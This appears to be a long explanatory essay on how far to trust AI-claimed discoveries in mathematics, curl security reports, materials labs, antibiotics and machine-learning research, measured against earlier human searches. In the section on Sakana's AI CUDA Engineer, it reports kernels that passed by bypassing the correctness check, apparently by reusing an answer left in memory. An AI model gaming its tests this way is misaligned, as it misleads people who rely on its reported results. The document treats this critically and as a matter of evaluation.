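The ten advances came out around the start of August. They included tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill many-dimensional space, and the first proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which group theorists had long wondered about. The tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

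The dispute that followed was over credit. OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called this plagiarism. The non-sofic groups came from combining ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed its wording.

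The dispute matters for counting searchers as well as for fairness. Someone who had failed to find a non-sofic group before 2016 had neither of the ideas that the AI combined, so that failure is almost no evidence about whether the combination works. Only people who searched after 2019 and knew both papers had the same chance. OpenAI's original wording implied that everyone had been stuck, but the number of relevant failed searches was probably small.

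In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied this.

### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It also disclosed how many problems its model had tried, about 4,000 according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The strongest result in number theory concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis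 says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The new proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a narrowing sliver near real part 1.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated one paper and the construction that two others had taken from it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more manuscripts that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. In total, 0.4% of the manuscripts were withdrawn and 2.4% were either withdrawn or repaired.

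The true error rate could be higher, because few people had read the papers. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had put the main results of 300 manuscripts into Lean, about 42% of the total. That left around 420 for people to check. If experts had examined all of these closely, three withdrawals would mean an error rate of 0.7%. If they had closely examined only 50, and all three withdrawals came from those, the rate would be 6%.

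Errors in a release like this also spread from paper to paper, as the sign error did. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, takes two of its steps from other new papers in the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

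Doubting the results without checking them was less accurate than trusting them. When a mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A reader who assumed the same of every paper would have been wrong about at least 300 of them.

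### The Riemann hypothesis

By November 2026, mathematicians had been trying and failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

Judged by search effort alone, this announcement had almost no chance of being right. In the earlier model, a claim from a searcher of the same kind has a 0.2% chance of being right after 100 failures, and this problem had surely seen more. But if a wrong proof would pass the checks once in 10,000 times and a correct one always would, passing raises 0.2% to about 95%. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, the maintainers of Lean's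 main library certified both the statement and the proof after running it through several independent checkers. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein's own checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), finished without errors.

A second claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Both claims followed the same history of failed attempts, and apart from their form, a reader on the morning of 20 November had about as much reason to doubt one as the other.

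Nobody yet understands Alpöge's proof from end to end. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the argument to 13 statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. The result is also weaker evidence about agents working alone than the October release. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

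### How much the human failures were worth

In software, an earlier failure to find a flaw lowers confidence partly because the flaw may not exist. That reason mostly doesn't apply in mathematics, because nearly every well-posed conjecture can be either proved or refuted, and either result counts as a discovery. Earlier failures in mathematics are mainly evidence of how hard the answer is to find.

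The failed-search model would give the AI a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of solving a problem that *n* people had failed to solve, if the AI searched as people do. Suppose each of the 4,000 problems in the October release had defeated the equivalent of 100 independent experts. The AI should then have solved about 39. It solved up to 372, or about 234 counting only full solutions. The formula gives those figures only if *n* is about 9 or 15, so 100 failed experts would have counted for about as much as a dozen in predicting this AI's success. The 100 is an assumption, but for famous problems it is more likely to be too low than too high.

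The next table compares the tests for which the number of problems tried is known.

| Test | Earlier searching | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | Often little | 700 | 4 new solutions (0.6%) |
| First Proof, OpenAI's internal model, February 2026 | Little, and a proof existed | 10 | About 5 |
| First Proof, best system in the second batch | Little, and a proof existed | 10 | 6 or 7 |
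| OpenAI's October release | Often heavy | About 4,000 | About 234 in full (6%) |

The success rate was ten times higher in October than in December, although the October problems were better known and, judging by search effort alone, one would have expected a lower rate. But earlier failures still had some value as evidence. AI solved more than half of the lemmas that experts had already proved and only about one in 17 of the problems that everyone had failed to solve, even though the October model was almost certainly the stronger one.

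### Why the record changed

The choice of easier problems explains much of the Aletheia study, but it fits the October results badly. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI. If the model tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, against 8% of the remaining 3,500. If obscurity explained its successes, it should have done better on the less important problems. However, OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself and may have spent more computing on the famous ones.

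Unreported failures can make a system look far more capable than it is. OpenAI announced ten successes in August without saying how many problems it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumor that the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. If they meant the August announcement, the company tried about 22 problems. These figures are too far apart to estimate the model's success rate from August alone, and the October count is much more useful. But hidden failures cannot make a proof wrong. A theorem that passes a sound proof checker is true however many attempts came before it, whereas a trading strategy chosen as the best of 10,000 probably did well by luck.

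Automatic checks explain why people could believe the results so quickly, but not fully how the AI found them. In August, the model put its arguments into Lean only after it had found them and people had helped turn them into manuscripts. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean proof when they came out, and OpenAI cautioned readers about those (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

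The remaining explanation is that the models became better at mathematics. First Proof is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because OpenAI tried the same ten problems on one model at several points in its training. The model solved problems 9 and 10 at first, later problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. Staff were also making suggestions and retrying, so training may not explain all of the improvement. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that by October most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says they took an average of about three hours of computing on its Pro service. A large increase in effort per problem therefore can't account for most of them, although the result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure. Luck at one company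 can't explain the progress either, because Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and Google had also made advances.

Where we know why an AI succeeded, it was usually because it did something that people do badly. The AI carried out a calculation that experts had found too tedious, and it combined ideas from papers that few people had read together. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Very few people could have attempted such a proof, so generations of failure were little evidence of whether it would work.

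Failures by AI now deserve more weight. OpenAI's model failed to solve about 3,600 of the problems it tried in October. If someone runs the same model again on one of them, and the two runs are as correlated as the repeated runs in the software study (about 0.4), its chance of finding a correct solution is about 5.6%, compared with 9.3% for a problem it has not yet tried. Its chance of producing a convincing wrong proof is no lower than before, so a single failed run lowers the odds that a claimed solution is right by at least 40%.

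## What became of AI bug reports in heavily tested software?

A program can contain hundreds of flaws, whereas a mathematical problem needs only one solution, so people can search the same code many times and count what each search finds. One of the best records of this comes from curl, the data-transfer program that Stenberg maintains. About 30 billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. It is fairly small, at 176,000 lines of code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) calculates that its developers have written each line about four times on average. They have also fuzzed it for years, run several analyzers on it and had outsiders audit it.

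When someone reports a security problem, curl's security team decides whether it is a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use to harm users), an ordinary bug, or not a bug. The project publishes each confirmed vulnerability with a severity from low to critical and a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared public catalog.

### How the share of correct reports fell and recovered

Before AI tools became common, about one in six reports to curl described a real vulnerability, according to a talk by Stenberg that Brockmeier (2026) covers in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By early July 2025, the share for that year was about 5%. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of submissions were AI slop and suspected that AI had written many of the others. One report from May 2025 included a detailed explanation and fake output from a debugging tool, and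 blamed a function that did not exist in curl. Three or four people looked at each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. With one real vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours reading reports for each real vulnerability.

Curl had paid rewards of $500 to $10,000, depending on severity, and Stenberg thought the money attracted bad reports. The project ended the payments in January 2026. Stenberg saw little change in early February, but from March the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed at 15–16% in April, at or slightly above its 2024 level, although almost every reporter now used AI.

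The number of reports also rose. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. The table combines these figures, setting the number of reports in 2024 to 100.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | About 15% | About 15 |
| 2025 | 200–250 | About 5% | 10–12 |
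| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 15–16% | 60–80 |

### Had the easy flaws run out?

Stenberg has suggested that the first AI tools to scan curl found more bugs because they had easier ones to find, and that new bugs are slowly becoming harder to find. The same reasoning could explain the low share of valid reports in 2025, because false alarms make up more of the reports as maintainers fix the real flaws. The rival explanation is that careless people asked a chatbot for a vulnerability and passed on whatever it produced. In his talk, Stenberg blamed people more than AI.

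Careless reports explain most of the fall in the share of reports confirmed, from 15% to 5%, but perhaps not all of it. If the number of good reports had stayed the same, the total would have had to triple to cause that fall. It rose only to between 2 and 2.5 times its old level, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities probably fell by between a sixth and a third. Reporters may have had fewer flaws left to find, but some good reports also arrived by other routes. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* describes a week in which the team confirmed none of the 12 reports on its usual submission site but received some good ones by email.

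The recovery in 2026 shows that curl was not running out of flaws. The code had fewer easy flaws than a year earlier, but reporters were finding vulnerabilities at four to five times the 2024 rate because AI had changed which flaws were easy to find. This change had begun while most AI reports were still worthless. In December 2025, people using AI had found all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

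A rise from 5% to 15.5% multiplies the odds that a report is right by about 3.5. Earlier searching can't have raised the prior, so by Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio of a typical report must have risen at least that much. Better models and the end of curl's rewards came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which curl's decision to stop paying can't explain.

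### Why one developer's models scored both 20% and 94%

In May 2026, curl's team received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organizations. According to the scan report, curl had been tested extensively, and anything more was unlikely to be found in its most heavily used parts. The scan found nothing in those parts, but the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities elsewhere in the code. The team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

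Anthropic's record across other software looks far better. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The company had sent 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. If each of the five curl findings had had a 94.2% chance of being valid, the chance that at most one would be valid was about 1 in 19,000.

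Most of that improbability comes from the definition of "valid". The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it. By that standard the ordinary bug in curl counts too, which makes two valid findings out of five. A count of two or fewer would happen about once in 570 tries. The firms might also have accepted the three cases of documented behavior as real bugs that nobody will fix. Then all five would be valid, which should happen 74% of the time.

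Five findings are also a small sample. By itself, one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. The three findings about documented behavior may all come from the same failure to consult the documentation, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated errors would be.

The two sets of findings differ in other ways. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Many of its published findings are memory errors, which a tool can confirm mechanically. The curl scan found no memory errors, and the model had "confirmed" its five findings only by rereading the code.

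Whether a real bug counts as a vulnerability also depends on the project's rules. Curl's team refuses to give CVE numbers to some real bugs that it considers almost impossible to run into. *A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a mistake in how curl checked certificates for a kind of host name that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team fixed the mistake but didn't call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026. Another project might have accepted the report as a vulnerability.

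A later scan makes a better comparison. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

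The scanner had identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, which is close to the firms' 94.2%. At the firms' rate, a sample of 45 would include four or more invalid findings about a quarter of the time. So when "valid" means roughly the same thing, the rate of valid findings in curl looks similar to the rate in other software. The scanner erred mainly in judging whether a problem endangered anyone. In one case, its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

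Outside firms and maintainers also disagree about severity. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, found that contractors gave the same severity as the model in 89% of 198 reports. In November, curl's team agreed with the scanner's rating for only four of the 45 findings. It accepted the one finding rated medium but lowered it to low, and it rejected 40 of the 44 rated low. This is partly because curl had begun to demand more before calling anything a vulnerability, so the team might have accepted some of the 40 in the spring.

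Anthropic's dashboard gives no comparable figure for how maintainers of less tested programs judge the same scanner's findings. It counts patches, which Anthropic considers a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 findings (6%), according to figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November, they had patched 629 of 5,087 (12%). Patches take time, so neither figure shows how many findings maintainers will eventually consider worth fixing.

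Giving a scanner a description of what a project considers a threat can prevent some of these errors. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans cost about a fifth less with such a description, because they no longer rediscovered documented design decisions. Three of the five findings in curl's May scan were also documented design decisions.

An agent that reports a flaw in curl therefore needs a separate confidence for each claim it makes. For much of 2026, about 15% of reports described a vulnerability and another 43% an ordinary bug, so about 58% described a real problem. Stenberg's posts mention only one high-severity vulnerability among the 81 that curl had confirmed by November. At that 15% rate, 81 vulnerabilities correspond to about 540 reports, so the chance that a given report describes a high-severity vulnerability is about 0.2%.

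### Flaws that decades of searching missed

Mythos Preview did much better in some other famous programs. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic describe a 27-year-old flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many services use. Researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz libraries like FFmpeg.

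In each run, an agent received a copy of the program and a short request to find a vulnerability. It started from one file, read the code, formed guesses and tested them by running the program. A final agent discarded findings that were real but trivial.

| Program | Age of the flaw | Runs | Total cost | Other findings from the same search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen |
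| FFmpeg | 16 years | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. We also can't infer that each run had a one in a thousand chance, because the agents started from different files and only a few of them may have studied the relevant code.

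Earlier searchers missed the two flaws for different reasons. The OpenBSD crash required two mistakes to combine. One was normally harmless, and the other mattered only under a condition that looks impossible, so a competent auditor could have read both parts of the code and had good reason to move on. In FFmpeg, a 2010 revision turned a harmless mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability. It takes effect only in video files with a structure that ordinary videos never have and that random changes are very unlikely to produce.

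Anthropic reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. In the terms used earlier, the tools examined the right spot every time but had almost no chance of detecting it, because each run showed only whether the line failed on that particular input. Suppose one random file in a billion would have exposed the flaw. Five million tries would then have had a 0.5% chance of finding it, so their failure would have barely changed the odds that the line was sound.

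Anthropic picked these two examples from thousands of findings, so they show that such flaws exist but not how often a claim to have found one is right. A broader test in the same work is more useful for comparing tools. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, all from a collection that its operators already fuzz. Two earlier Claude models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview caused 595. A single pass by either earlier model would have missed more than half of the crashes Mythos Preview found, so its failure to find a crash at an entry point was weak evidence that the code was sound.

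Mythos Preview found dozens of flaws in OpenBSD and, a few weeks later, one in curl. Unlike OpenBSD and FFmpeg, curl had already been searched thoroughly by AI. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, its developers had made between 200 and 300 fixes prompted by tools from three companies. All three programs are decades old, so age can't explain the difference. Mythos Preview was another searcher of the same kind for curl, but may have been closer to a new kind for OpenBSD and FFmpeg. The amount of effort may also have differed, because curl received one scan of unknown cost and OpenBSD received a thousand runs.

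### What repeated scanning found

The research group Epoch AI took the first view. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded in June that earlier AI tools seemed to have found all the vulnerabilities in curl that Mythos Preview could otherwise have found. That may have been right about Mythos Preview, but curl still had many more flaws. Two weeks after publishing the results of the Mythos scan, Stenberg had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and by 12 June he had 18. He warned readers who called curl one of the most scrutinized programs in the world that it could still have security problems.

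The next table lists the scans of curl for which Stenberg or the searchers published results.

| Search in 2026 | What it reported | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 issues of all kinds | 1 |
| Repeat scans with Mythos, OpenAI's Codex Security and Zeropath, August | Nothing new | 0 |
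| AISLE, late August | 29 issues | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 |

Stenberg (2026) writes in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that one engineer spent a week on the June search, presumably using OpenAI's models. Most of the other 21 issues were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

The August results come closest to an experiment. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the company sent 29 reports to curl's team, which within days had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. According to AISLE, the team dismissed only one report as a false positive and treated the rest as ordinary bugs.

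A tool with an independent 50% chance of finding each of those six flaws would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of missing them all, so the other tools must have had a much lower chance of finding them. Their empty lists were good evidence that they had already found what they could detect, but poor evidence that curl had no flaws left. The six flaws affected only narrow configurations, and different systems may well check different ones. This fits the limited overlap between tools in the rediscovery studies.

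AISLE sells its system, so it has a financial interest in this comparison. However, Stenberg published the empty lists before AISLE's results, and curl's own team decided which reports to accept. We don't know how much computing each company used. AISLE had also been working on curl's code for about a year by then, so the difference may be partly due to its staff's experience.

AISLE then audited curl and found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities published with the October release. On 15 September, three weeks after Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more, an Anthropic researcher using the new OSS-Scanner reported a vulnerability that curl rated high, the first at that level since October 2023. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so the find could be due to a better model, a different way of running the old one, or more computing power. An owner who had concluded in August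 that Anthropic's next claim about curl would probably be unfounded would have dismissed the most important report of the year.

So the yield fell to nothing when people repeated a scan with the same tools, but curl's total did not fall. Its 81 confirmed vulnerabilities by November match the number its reward program brought in between 2019 and July 2025. The team's acceptance rate for reported issues did not decline steadily either. It was 20% in May, 5% in June, 21% in August and 11% in November, though the samples are small and the June list included issues that nobody had called vulnerabilities.

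Most of the findings did become less important, however. Stenberg complains that AI tools now test strange combinations of options that no real program would use, treat every oddity as a vulnerability, and report problems that no user has ever run into. He wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part in OSS-Scanner if its findings stayed so trivial, even though the scanner had found the serious flaw two months earlier.

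Some of the later flaws may also have been newly introduced. Curl's developers make about ten changes a day, and each can introduce a mistake. When they publish a repair, many people immediately have AI models look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code or for gaps in the repair. A scan that found nothing in the spring is therefore no evidence about code written in the summer. It is also weaker evidence than it seems about old code once searchers have learned from a repair what to look for.

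In April, Stenberg relayed a suggestion that AI scanning would reach a plateau within a few years, as fuzzing had. The 2026 record can't show whether this is right, because a growing but unknown number of people were scanning curl that year. If their number grew faster than the number of vulnerabilities they found, each person was already finding fewer on average.

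## What became of AI discoveries in laboratories and machine-learning research?

It takes longer to check whether a powder is a new compound, or whether a new training method will help anyone else, than to see whether a program crashes or to test a proof with a proof checker. Somebody has to take measurements, interpret them and compare the result with earlier work. When an AI system does all of this itself, outsiders may need months or years to find out whether it was right.

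### Were the A-Lab's compounds new?

The A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, is a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or very nearly so. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures by analogy with similar compounds, and another program suggested changes when those recipes failed. The lab identified each product by measuring how it scattered X-rays and comparing the pattern of peaks with those expected from candidate compounds.

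Chemists have been heating mixtures like these for more than a century, so the field was well searched even if nobody had tried every combination. The lab's success rate was another reason for suspicion. About 30% of its 353 recipes produced their target, and most of the compounds it made came from recipes modeled on old ones. If an ordinary recipe has a 30% chance of making a compound, ten independent attempts will all fail only 3% of the time. So unless hardly anyone had tried to make these compounds, chemists had already made many of them.

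The chemist Robert Palgrave disputed the results on social media soon after publication. In 2024, Josh Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues published a full reanalysis, which concluded that the lab had made no new materials. Much of the dispute was about disorder. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals share positions at random. The A-Lab took its targets from a database that represents compounds as ordered, so a compound long known in its disordered form could look new. The X-ray patterns of the two forms often differ by only a few faint extra peaks, so they are weak evidence for one form over the other. Leeman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

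Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, argued that additional data confirmed the compounds. As Chemistry World reports, he accepted that a person could have analyzed the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, in which they acknowledged that their claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation. In the corrected paper, they explain that the targets were "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe-writing models.

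The corrected paper counts 36 successes among 57 targets and lists four more as inconclusive because known compounds give similar X-ray patterns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports this as 36 of 40 claimed successes upheld, or 90%. But the team also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so a correctly identified compound isn't necessarily new, and the 90% rate is compatible with no new discoveries at all. According to the critics, some of the A-Lab's claims were false and others were true but already known. An agent that looks up the paper could be misled, because a summary line on the corrected version still credits the lab with "41 novel compounds".

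AI predictions of new materials have drawn similar objections. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique that found little evidence that the candidates in GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals, were at once new, credible and useful. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites a paper subtitled "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", about a model that generates crystal structures.

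### An antibiotic that other laboratories confirmed

Antibiotics are another heavily searched field. Drug companies screened molecules for decades and eventually found very few new antibiotics. In 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on tests of how 2,335 molecules affected the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. The team tested the 99 ranked highest, and 51 of them stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 ranked lowest. Earlier researchers had studied one of the 51, now called halicin, as a possible treatment for diabetes. It killed many drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and worked against infections in mice.

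Independent laboratories, including a group in Riyadh that tested several drug-resistant strains in 2021, have since found that halicin kills bacteria. This success was less surprising than the history of the field suggests. Thousands of people had looked for antibiotics, but hardly any had tried this molecule on bacteria, so few earlier failures were relevant. Growing bacteria in a dish is also a simple test that other laboratories can repeat in days. Halicin shares a chemical feature, a nitro group attached to a ring, with the old antibiotic metronidazole, so the discovery was more modest than finding a wholly new kind of drug. Success in dishes and mice is also far from proof that a drug will help patients.

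### Sakana's AI Scientist

In machine-learning research, anyone with enough computing power can rerun an experiment, but it is harder to tell whether the idea behind it is new. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, programs the experiments and writes the papers, at about $15 per paper. It checked whether an idea was new by searching a database of papers.

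When Joeran Beel and two colleagues tested the system in early 2025, they found that it relied on simple keyword searches and labeled well-known ideas as novel. One of these was micro-batching, a sound but established technique in which a program splits its training examples into small groups. Programming errors made 42% of the system's experiments fail before they could establish anything. Machine-learning researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and an idea that a model trained on those papers readily produces has probably occurred to some of the researchers too.

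A later version did better with reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sakana submitted three papers by this version to a workshop at a leading conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

That is weak evidence of a discovery, because peer review at these conferences is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. If a weak paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, at least one of three such papers will get in 58% of the time, though in this case, at least, the number of submissions is known.

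### What a hundredfold speed-up should have suggested

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on a graphics chip. The company reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a software library widely used in AI research. A reader could have judged the hundredfold figure without reading the code.

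The reader could have first considered who had already searched. PyTorch gets many of its most important operations from Nvidia, which makes the chips and employs specialists to tune software for them. AI companies spend so much on computing that even a 10% gain is valuable, and whoever finds one can use it the same day. Because many capable people had a strong incentive to search, "someone would have found it already" is a strong argument.

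The hardware also sets a limit. A chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data in a second. Let *u* be the share that the existing program uses of whichever limit it reaches first. Nobody can then speed up the same work on the same chip by more than

maximum speed-up = 1 / u

| Claimed speed-up | Most of the chip's capacity that the old program can have been using |
|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 87% |
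| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1% |

A well-tuned multiplication of large matrices often uses more than half of a chip's capacity, so further tuning could not double its speed. A hundredfold gain would be possible only if Nvidia's specialists had left 99% of the chip's capacity unused.

The exception is a program that gets the right answer with less work. Suppose two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns are multiplied, and one has only zeros off its diagonal. The general method takes about 69 billion multiplications, but a program that skips the zeros needs only about 17 million. That program would run much faster, although reading the numbers from memory still takes time. A reader who sees a huge speed-up should ask what work the new program leaves out and whether that work was necessary to get the right answer.

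The system generated many candidate programs and favored the fastest that passed the test, which made a fault in the test more likely to matter. A program that skips the calculation is extremely fast, so the system will favor it if it can pass. If each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting such a fault, the chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates does is 9.5%.

Suppose that one in 1,000 heavily tuned operations can be improved a hundredfold, and that the system finds the improvement half the time. A report of a hundredfold gain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.095, or about 5, which raises the probability that the gain is real from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. Now suppose that one in three operations can be improved by 15%, that the system finds the improvement half the time, and that faults in the test or the timing produce a false 15% gain 2% of the time. A report of a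 15% gain then has a 93% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

Users who ran Sakana's kernels soon found that one with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the original program. The test had run the original first, and the kernel seems to have reused the correct answer left in the computer's memory. When a user reversed the order, the kernel failed. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in a number of cases, so the claims for those kernels were false.

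### Smaller gains in crowded contests

AI systems have since made real improvements to code that experts had already tuned, but much smaller ones. In January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover improved a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The expert engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said its strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. This is only their judgment, but they knew the human attempts well and had little reason to be generous.

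The same pattern appears in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, counted four records from late 2025 to early 2026 credited to an AI agent alongside a person. For example, one agent combined several steps into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel reads memory. METR considers these contributions relatively shallow.

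The company Prime Intellect later gave agents a version of the task without internet access, so they couldn't copy other people's entries. The starting program needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

A model can also gain from an idea that others have considered and dropped. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes how Fable set a record in a similar contest to train an image classifier. It used progressive resizing, which means training on smaller images first. Two earlier models had cut their training time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the schedule. Both considered progressive resizing but never tried it, so their runs hardly count as failed searches for this improvement.

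### Can agents match a recent human discovery?

In these contests, agents improve a program that people have already written. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. In the human method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat. Large AI companies work hard on methods of this kind, so an easy improvement was unlikely.

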